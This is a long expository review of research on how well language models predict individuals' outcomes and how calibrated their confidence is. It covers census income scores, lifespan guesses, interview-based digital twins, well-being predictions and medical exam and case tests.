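| Outcome | GPT-4's error | N* against a random forest | N* against a penalised regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24% wrong | at least 590 | at least 676 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 41 | at least 59 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean squared error) | at least 17 | at least 20 |
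| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

GPT-4 predicted smoking slightly more accurately than home ownership, but its knowledge of smoking had no demonstrable value. Most people do not smoke, so an algorithm trained on a single respondent will usually have been trained on a non-smoker. If it then predicts that nobody smokes, it will be right about most people. A model can therefore reach 77% accuracy with a lot of knowledge about an outcome or almost none.

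GPT-4 could not have memorised these answers, because the survey released them after the model's training data ended. Two Llama 3 models made errors of a similar size. But Gao and colleagues asked for answers without probabilities, so their results don't show whether the models would have been less confident about the outcomes they predicted badly.

Further training on life histories can improve such predictions. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a medium-sized model from Mistral on the German Socio-Economic Panel, another household survey. They wrote out the lives of 65,606 people as dated events, such as finishing school, starting a job, marrying or receiving a diagnosis, and kept a fifth of the people for testing. Given a life history cut off at a random point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost,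 a widely used algorithm that combines many decision trees. The gap was much larger when the prediction also had to include the person's age at the event (35.3% against 15.0%).

Some of these events are easy to predict. Military service that has started nearly always ends, and the researchers entered a retirement at 67 for anyone without an earlier one on record. Deaths were much harder to predict: when the next event was a death, the model predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for XGBoost. When the model missed a death, it usually predicted an illness instead. The model produces one future for each person without calibrated probabilities, so users cannot tell from its output that it could hardly get a retirement wrong but usually misses a death. Liu and colleagues consider such probabilities critical before anyone applies the model to individuals.

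### From a census record to a risk score

Cruz and colleagues directly tested the probabilities that language models give, using the American Community Survey, which has records on about 3.2 million US residents. Their software, folktexts, turns each record into a question for a language model. The main task was to predict whether a working person earned more than $50,000 a year, which 37% of the workers did.

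Each prompt first named the population, then listed ten facts about the person, including age, occupation, education, working hours, sex and race. It ended with the survey's question about income and two answers, A for below $50,000 and B for above. The researchers rescaled the model's probabilities for the two letter tokens to get a risk score for a high income. Models can favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked the question again with the answers swapped and averaged the two scores.

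They ran 17 language models, eight base and nine instruction-tuned, on 160,000 records, and trained XGBoost on 1.5 million other records for comparison. Most of the language models ranked people well without any such training. The instruction-tuned models had AUCs from 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.90 for XGBoost. However, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.16 to 0.63, while XGBoost's was close to zero.

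A poorly calibrated model can rank people well and still misclassify most of them. The base version of Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.81, so it usually gave a higher score to a person who earned more than $50,000 than to one who didn't. But when the researchers counted every score above 0.5 as a prediction of high income, the predictions were correct for only 38% of people. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been correct for 63%.

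Base models gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, while instruction-tuned models often gave scores close to 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 before instruction tuning and overconfident by 0.22 afterwards. Its AUC, which measures how well its scores separate high earners from low earners, stayed at 0.86.

This happened even when the prompt contained very little information. In one experiment with Mixtral 8x7B, another Mistral model, the researchers began with only a person's birthplace and race and added two facts at a time. Both the base and instruction-tuned versions were appropriately less confident with fewer facts, but the instruction-tuned version's scores were always much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

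Instruction-tuned models usually did better when the researchers asked them for a number ("What is the probability that this person's yearly income is above $50,000?") instead of a letter.

| Model | ECE, letter | ECE, number | AUC, letter | AUC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (tuned) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
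| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2B (tuned) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The small loss in AUC probably comes from rounding. Models use only a few different numbers, so many people receive the same score and are no longer ranked against each other.

The improvement in calibration is surprising because Terranova and colleagues found that stated numbers were the least accurate measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions. The census prompt asked for the probability of an outcome, whereas requests for confidence typically ask about an answer the model has already given. Because models tend to overrate their own answers, this difference could explain the discrepancy, but neither study tested that explanation.

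The result for GPT-4o mini also did not carry over to other questions about the same population. When asked for a number, the model had an ECE of 0.23 on whether a person had a job and 0.22 on whether a young adult had recently moved house. On the second question, its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance, and its accuracy was 73%, the same as giving everyone the more common answer. The small Gemma 2B model was well calibrated on that question, with an ECE of 0.02, but its AUC was 0.50, so it could not distinguish people who had moved from those who had not. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the five questions in the study, but not the same model each time. An employer or lender could find a well-calibrated model for a given question only by testing on people whose outcomes were already known.

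These results are for models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may do better, as they did at recognising AI-generated portraits, but researchers still use the same kind of score. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) uses it to predict whether patients will survive 90 days, with Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba. According to the paper, rescaling two token probabilities does not turn them into a calibrated risk of death.

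### Lower scores for the same chance of a high income

Average calibration can hide differences between groups. The instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian people with the same true probability of a high income. For 01.AI's Yi 34B, the gap was 0.13. Cruz and colleagues estimated the true probability from the share of high earners among people of the same race with similar scores.

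Suppose a lender accepts a score of at least 0.6 as evidence of a high income, and 60% of Asian applicants and 60% of Black applicants earn more than $50,000. If the Asian applicants' average score is 0.65, a gap of 0.17 puts the Black applicants' average at 0.48. Most Black applicants could then fall below the cutoff while most Asian applicants meet it, even though the same share of each group has a high income.

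These two models had the largest gaps. The pattern was weaker in the others, and some base models erred in the opposite direction, giving Black people scores that were too high compared with other groups' scores. The spread of the scores may explain part of this. A base model that scores everyone near 0.5 underestimates high earners, who are disproportionately Asian in this data, and overestimates low earners, who are disproportionately Black. An instruction-tuned model pushes scores towards 0 and 1, which exaggerates the difference between these groups.

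If this explanation is right, a model can treat racial groups differently without using race directly. The researchers shuffled each of the ten facts among the people, measured how much the AUC fell, and found that race had the least influence on the ranking. Deleting race from the prompt might therefore leave much of the gap in place. Asking GPT-4o mini for a number narrowed the differences between racial groups in its scores.

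### Scores that are too high or too low for everyone

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) used folktexts on a much wider range of data. They gave four models up to 1,000 records from each of 31 public datasets. Many of the datasets were about people, and others were about mushrooms, taxi rides or grains of rice. The models read each record and chose between two answers, with no examples to learn from. The table shows how GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, did on six questions about people.

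| Question | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Will a critically ill patient die in hospital? | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Will this customer open a fixed-term deposit? | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Does this person have diabetes, judging by lifestyle? | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Has this young adult recently moved house? | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Is this borrower a good or bad credit risk? | 0.50 | 0.33 |

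The bank could use the model's scores to decide which customers to call first about a deposit, but not to forecast how many would accept. A lender could not use the credit scores for either ranking or forecasting.

An overconfident model typically gives scores that are too high for likely outcomes and too low for unlikely ones. Ren and colleagues often found instead that nearly all of a model's scores for a question were too high, or nearly all were too low. They suggest that models correctly link facts to an outcome but wrongly estimate how common the outcome is. They think this pattern contradicts the earlier finding of overconfidence.

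The two findings can be reconciled, because a score that is too high can make a model either overconfident or underconfident. If a model gives everyone a 0.4 chance of an outcome that only 10% have, it answers "no" with 60% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so it is underconfident. If it gives everyone a 0.7 chance of an outcome that 40% have, it answers "yes" with 70% confidence and is right 40% of the time, so it is overconfident. The scores are 0.3 too high in both cases. This kind of error is also easier to correct than a bad ranking, if someone knows the real base rate.

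Even badly scaled scores can help a user spot likely mistakes. Predictions with scores closer to 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate, so a lender could let the model handle those cases and pass applications with scores near 0.5 to a person. Ren and colleagues simulated this kind of abstention by measuring how often a right answer had a more extreme score than a wrong one. This measure, the AUC, ranged from about 0.4, which is worse than chance, to nearly 0.9.

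Abstention worked best on questions where the model already ranked people well. This limits its value as a safeguard, because a model that predicts an outcome poorly is also worse at identifying which of its answers are wrong. GPT-4o ranked borrowers no better than chance on the credit question, so abstaining on the doubtful cases would probably have helped little.

A model's success at predicting one fact about borrowers would give a lender only weak evidence that it could predict another fact about them. The researchers created 285 further tasks, each made by hiding a different fact in one of the datasets and asking the models to predict it from the rest. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC, and the other 81% was between questions about the same data.

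The spread of a model's scores was a better guide to how well it ranked people. GPT-4o mini had an average AUC of 0.72 across all tasks, but 0.84 on those where the standard deviation of its scores was at least 0.4. A model that gives almost everyone the same score probably can't distinguish them using their records. But a wide spread is evidence only of good ranking, not of good calibration. In the census experiments, instruction tuning spread Llama 3 70B's scores widely and made its calibration worse without improving its AUC.

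All these tests treat the recorded outcome as the right answer, which can be misleading if earlier decisions affected it. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, give the example of child welfare. Some children in the records avoided harm because an agency investigated and helped them. A model that accurately predicts recorded outcomes will give similar children a low risk, and a caseworker who relies on it may then withhold the help that kept the earlier children safe. Calibration to the records does not tell the caseworker what would happen without help, which is what the decision requires.

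Language models often miss this problem when they build prediction tools themselves. Zhang and Coston asked models to write the code for such tools. When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, five of the newest models available in September 2026 dealt with it in 23% of their responses about child welfare and 2% of those about healthcare. When the prompt described how past decisions had affected the outcomes, they dealt with it almost every time.

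### Guessing an age at death

Census and bank records show only what happened to each person, so researchers have to estimate the underlying probabilities from groups. LifeEval, a lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, avoids this difficulty because official life tables give the probabilities directly. Each of the 11 models tested predicted people's ages at death and gave its confidence that a prediction was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

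Life tables list the chance qᵢ that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. For a person now aged a, the chance of reaching age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁)…(1 − qᵢ₋₁),

and the chance that a guess of k is right to within r years is the sum of Sᵢ × qᵢ over all ages from k − r to k + r.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a 90-year-old woman has a 20% chance of dying at each age she reaches from 90 onwards. Her chance of dying at 90 is 0.2, at 91 it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and at 92 it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. These add up to 0.488, so a model that guesses she will die at 91 should state about 49% confidence that it is right to within a year.

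For 10 of the 11 models, guesses had on average a 53% to 55% chance of being right, close to the best possible 56.8%. The models' confidence in their guesses varied far more.

| Model | Type | Average confidence | True chance | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
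| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Averaged over all the models, stated confidence changed much less than it should have when the question became harder. It was 34.2% for guesses that had to be right to within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses with a margin of 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists have documented this pattern, called the hard–easy effect, in people since the 1970s. Someone using these models to plan a pension would be too confident in an exact age and not confident enough in a broad range.

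The last column of the table gives the slope of the effect, which is how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable chance of success falls. The slope would be about 0 if confidence fell as fast as that chance. For Claude Haiku 3 it was about 1, the value expected if confidence stayed the same however hard the question was.

The hard–easy effect can arise whenever confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, even without a general tendency to be overconfident. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a model faces three questions on which its true chances of being right are 10%, 50% and 90%, and its confidence moves only half as far from the average as it should. Its stated confidence will be 30%, 50% and 70%. The average is exactly right, but the model is overconfident by 20 points on the hard question and underconfident by 20 points on the easy one.

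The same model can therefore look overconfident on a set of hard questions and too cautious on a set of easy ones. This happened in the study's other tests, where most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and underconfident on simple science questions. But regression to the mean cannot explain everything, because the six chat models' confidence on LifeEval was too high overall as well as too slow to change. It averaged 66.5%, against a true chance of 52.8%.

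### Why the reasoning models did better

Five of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between their confidence and the true chance of success was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. They also gave more precise numbers, with multiples of 5% making up 61.1% of their confidence ratings, compared with 91.4% for the chat models.

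Michael and colleagues compare this with research on people, who become less overconfident when they consider what they do not know or why they may be wrong. Longer reasoning might have a similar effect on a model. But the chat models also had to write brief reasoning before they answered, and that was evidently not enough. The chat group also included smaller and older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3, so comparing the groups cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

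Another possibility is that some models had memorised the life tables, which are public. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of such figures in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from o3. When the researchers removed every suspicious answer, the average ECE was 0.044 for the reasoning models and 0.133 for the chat models.

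That comparison is weak because fewer than 50 answers remained for each of those three models. The best evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose reasoning almost never showed strong signs of using memorised tables. Their ECEs on the hundreds of answers that remained were 0.037 and 0.071, better than any chat model's. Memorised tables therefore cannot explain the whole advantage, although a model could use such figures without writing them down.

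Claude Sonnet 4 was well calibrated on lifespans but overconfident on other tasks. Its confidence in its guesses about age at death averaged 49.8%, slightly below their true chance of being right, which was 54.0%. On the logic puzzles, it averaged 71% confidence and got 45% right. In another test, the researchers showed it answers to factual questions as if they were its own. About half were deliberately false, but its confidence in the answers averaged 96%.

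## Predicting the typical group member instead of the person

In the lifespan test, the best guess for age at death was the same for two women of the same age, however differently their lives would turn out. Most questions about people have this difficulty. When a model has little information about someone, the guess with the smallest average error is near the average for people like them.

Suppose five people with similar records rate their life satisfaction at 3, 7, 7, 8 and 10 out of 10. A model that cannot tell them apart does best by predicting 7 for everyone. This is the mean of their ratings, which minimises the average squared error. It is also the median, which minimises the average absolute error, and the most common rating, which gives the most exact matches. The predictions are off by 1.6 points on average, but by 4 points for the person who answered 3.

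With more information, the predictions can differ from person to person, but only as far as the information justifies. If r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, the predictions with the least squared error satisfy

standard deviation of predictions = r × standard deviation of outcomes,

and they account for r² of the variance in the outcomes. A correlation of 0.20 therefore accounts for 4% of the variance. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best predictions have one of only 0.4, and the typical error falls from 2 points to 1.96. Someone 4 points less satisfied than average would, on average, get a prediction just 0.16 points below average.

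Predicting the typical group member's answer for each person is sensible if the aim is a low average error. These predictions mislead when a model gives them without a range, because a "7" looks the same whether everyone in the group is close to 7 or their answers run from 3 to 10.

### Digital twins built from interviews

Researchers have given models far more information about each person to try to predict the individual rather than the group average. In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives a real person's data and answers questions as that person.

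In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a language model to simulate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers put the whole transcript into the model's prompt and asked it to answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

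The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. The participants matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers, so the twins' normalised accuracy was

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

The division makes sense, because no twin can reliably predict an answer that the person changes within two weeks. But as with predictions of smoking, a twin can often be right just by giving the most common answer, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that the twin captured 85% of what makes someone different from other people.

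A November 2026 revision, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much this matters. The last column of the table shows how far each method closed the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
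| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A method that ignores the person scores 0.75, so a ratio of 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds. The interviews still helped a lot. With only demographic facts, the twins' answers matched the model's generic answers more often (75%) than those of the people they represented (61%). With interviews and survey answers, they matched the person's answers more often (73%) than the generic ones (64%). The extra information did not help in economic games played for real money, where the twins' predictions were about as accurate as predicting the average choice.

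Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected its data before founding the company.

### Close answers and a correlation of 0.20

A second group of twins was built from survey answers alone. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, thinking, finances and background, which took 2.42 hours on average. In a first test, twins built from these answers predicted people's responses about 88% as accurately as people reproduced their own.

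Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as their attitude to hiring algorithms or their willingness to share a news article. The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The researchers measured accuracy by the distance between the two answers:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

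If a person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
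| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers improved its accuracy by only 0.014 over the plain model. The improvement over a model given just 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlation between predicted and actual answers improved more, but the predictions still accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The simulated twins' answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

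Accuracy and correlation can diverge because accuracy measures how close each twin's answer is to the person's, while correlation measures whether the twins differ from each other in the same way as the people do. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. If both twins answer 3, each is one point off, and their answers don't show who feels less in control. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but their answers are in the right order.

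This also helps explain why one study reported 85% and the other a correlation of 0.20. Park and colleagues scored each twin over many questions. Nearly everyone agrees with some statements more than others, so a twin that always gives the average answer to each question will track the pattern of almost anyone's answers. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people, one outcome at a time. The average answer can't predict how people differ on an outcome because it is the same for everyone. The studies also used different information and different questions, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

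### Why richer profiles add so little

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the twins' predictions in four datasets, including the one collected by Peng and colleagues, with a method that gave everyone the average of other participants' answers to the same question. The average was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. It had one advantage, because it used human answers to the new question, which the twins did not have. But the comparison shows that a method can score well without using any information about the person.

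The researchers then subtracted the average answer to each question from both the people's answers and the predictions, leaving how far each person differed from the average. The models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in these differences.

People answer inconsistently, so some of the remaining variance could be noise that nobody could predict. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so this can be checked. About 61% of the variance in how people differed from the average was stable, and the model accounted for about 5%. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, not a general tendency to give high or low answers. For example, a woman might oppose a tax that people with similar views usually support. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers to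 the same questions recovered 58%.

Giving the language model more detail about each person helped only a little. On the data from Peng and colleagues, the share of variance explained rose from 0.1% with no profile to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full profile. A conventional regression using the same profiles explained 9.0%, so the profiles contained information that the language model did not use. However, the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions.

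Further training on people's answers made the twins' answers more varied but no more accurate about individuals. In one case, the typical spread of their answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the twins recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences as before. A set of simulated people can therefore look realistically diverse even when it gives the unusual answers to the wrong individuals.

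Twins do better when the new questions are close to ones the person has already answered. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel and tested them on 183 withheld questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590, which accounts for about 35% of the variance. Adding more answers per person brought diminishing returns. The performance of Ahn and colleagues' model also varied by subject. It recovered far more of the differences between people on ten questions about government policy than on 29 others.

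Giving a model only the relevant facts about a person can work better than giving it everything. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, whether particular people would buy particular products at a given price. They replaced each person's full survey record with seven answers about restraint in spending and taste for distinctive brands, along with a rule for when each trait should matter. Across 30 new people and 20 new products, the share of correct predictions rose from 57.3% to 62.3%. It rose from 55.8% to 62.6% when measured against the answers the same people gave in a later survey wave. For comparison, people repeated their own decisions 85% of the time.

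Even this improvement may have little to do with knowing the individual. Deng and colleagues also trained a simple decision tree on other people's purchases. It was right 65.8% of the time, and swapping one person's seven answers for another's changed none of its decisions, so it had evidently learned which products people tend to buy. A second tree, which used summary scores for the two traits, was right 68.5% of the time, about 3 points higher than when it was given the wrong person's scores. On questions about cognitive biases, selecting facts in the same way had no detectable benefit.

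### Too little variation within groups

The largest recent test of this narrowing is *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026). It used the World Values Survey to describe 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories to six current models. The descriptions covered topics such as work, family, religion, income and recent hardship. Each model predicted the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

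Among people in the same income group, real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The models' predictions varied less. Their average standard deviation ranged from 0.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (60% too low) to 1.64 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (24% too low). For the other four models, it was 53% to 59% too low.

The models preserved differences between the groups much better. Real satisfaction rose by 0.22 points for each step up a ten-step income scale, and predicted satisfaction rose by 0.24 to 0.28 points. The models also reproduced the finding that poorer people differ more from one another than richer people do, although the predicted differences were too small in absolute terms. A government could use such predictions to learn that satisfaction tends to rise with income, but could not safely use them to count how many poor people are deeply dissatisfied, because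 the models often got the share of very low and very high answers wrong.

Part of this narrowing comes from the prompt, which asked for the one whole number that the person would most likely give. The best answer is usually near the middle. Conventional regressions trained on the survey also gave predictions that were too close together. By the formula at the start of this section, GPT-5.6 Luna's spread, 40% of the human spread, would be right for a model whose predictions correlated at 0.40 with people's answers within the groups. Gemini's wider spread is therefore not necessarily an advantage, since predictions that vary more than the information justifies have larger errors.

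The problem begins when someone treats the predictions as the people's own answers. Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer helps to prevent this. When Park and colleagues did so, Claude Opus 5.5 was well calibrated even when it had only demographic facts. But those forecasts were hardly better than giving everyone the base rates of the answers, with a skill of only 0.03, compared with 0.28 for forecasts made with interviews and survey answers. Unlike a single answer, the probabilities from demographic facts correctly showed how little can be inferred about an individual from those facts.

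### The people misjudged most

Predictions near the average are most wrong for people far from it. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues had four older models predict how 64,000 people in 64 countries rated their lives. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. Their errors were smallest for people who gave ratings between 6 and 8, larger near 10, and largest at 4 or below. The regression had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

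Models can also misjudge the group's average. After adjustment for income, health and other personal circumstances, satisfaction in the surveyed countries ranged from 2.1 points below the U.S. level to 1.0 point above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the U.S. level, even though the prompts named the country. The models overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, and missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico and Colombia.

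Predictions of personality can also be least accurate for people who are unlike most of their group. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 users and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as each user. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so high guesses were close for most of them. Two smaller models had an average error of only 0.47 without reading any posts.

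Predictions are also less accurate for some social groups than for others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Park and colleagues found the lowest accuracy among people who had not finished high school and those with household incomes under $10,000. These people also changed their own answers most over two weeks, so some of the gap may arise because their answers are harder for anyone to predict. The political pattern is less consistent, since among twins built from interviews, those of political moderates were the least accurate.

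A low average error can hide all of this because unusual people are a minority. Suppose 90 patients rate their life satisfaction at 7 and ten rate it at 2. A model that predicts 7 for everyone has an average error of 0.5 points, while a model that is one point off for every patient has an average error of 1 point. If a clinic offered help to everyone with a predicted score below 5, it would reach none of the ten dissatisfied patients using the first model and all ten using the second.

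## Diagnosis and prognosis for patients

Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) cites a survey in which 81% of American physicians used AI for tasks such as keeping up with research and writing discharge notes, and 74% expected it to help with diagnosis. Three kinds of evidence bear on how far physicians can trust a model's confidence about a patient, and they are easy to confuse.

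Examination questions, which supply the necessary facts and have one agreed answer, test whether a model's confidence matches its medical knowledge. Written cases test reasoning about a particular patient, but the author chooses which facts to include and what counts as correct. Only the outcomes of real patients can show whether a model's risk estimates are calibrated.

A language model that is well calibrated on exam questions can still be poorly calibrated on patients. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical model of the same name that was well calibrated on three sets of knowledge questions, with an expected calibration error of 0.03 to 0.06. Its estimates of hospital patients' risk of death averaged 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. According to *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, only a minority of studies reported calibration.

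### Examination questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each question, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
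| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by specialty. The average expected calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that training text may cover some specialties better, or that questions in preventive medicine have more debatable answers. They did not control for difficulty, so the hard–easy effect could also explain the difference.

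Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so an ECE of 0.10 does not mean, as has been claimed, that at least one in every ten decisions involves a confidently wrong recommendation. A model that is 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero, yet all its errors are confident. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10 without ever being highly confident.

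*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from the same collection, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and counted wrong answers with a stated confidence of about 80% or more. GPT-5 made these confident errors on 3.4% of the questions and GPT-4o on 18.0%. Mistral 7B, a small open model, made them on 49.8%, because it got half the questions wrong and almost always stated high confidence.

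The researchers then tried to make the questions less certain, first by adding warnings, the strongest of which said that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 91% to 90%, and the other models' confidence also changed little. There was little reason for confidence to fall, because the questions themselves were unchanged and the models answered them about as accurately as before. Tahermazandarani and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

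In a second, more revealing change, the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer."

| Model | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 87% | 37% | 42% |
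| Mistral 7B | 99% | 100% | 24% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 97% | 16% | 83% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it lowered its confidence more and made fewer than half as many confident errors. Llama 3 8B became more confident. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, but its token probability for the chosen option averaged only 28%, close to the 25% expected from a random choice among four options.

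The researchers aimed to imitate missing clinical information, but they removed the correct answer from the list of options and left the clinical facts in place. A model could have enough information to reach the answer but be unable to select it. The experiment shows that models often choose a wrong option when no right one is available, but not what they would do with a patient whose blood test had not come back.

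### Written cases

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 short cases in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one, a patient with no brain takes a blood thinner, which usually raises the suspicion of a brain bleed. Another involves measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended a special forehead cuff that does not exist. About half the cases offered the option to seek more information.

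Five physicians averaged 66% on these cases. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and o1 got 48%. To measure confidence, the researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by no more than ten days, and checked how often the answer stayed the same. The leading models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller ones even more so.

In 20 of the cases, most of the physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of these and consistently wrong on eight. It could therefore have helped with some of the cases that most physicians missed, but its consistency was almost no guide to whether its answer was right. The researchers designed the cases to mislead models, and the models date from around the end of 2024, so the scores don't show how often today's models make such errors in ordinary care.

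*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 ordinary teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, with optional reasoning settings turned off. Each case went from a differential diagnosis (a list of possible causes) to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where their failure rates often exceeded 80%.

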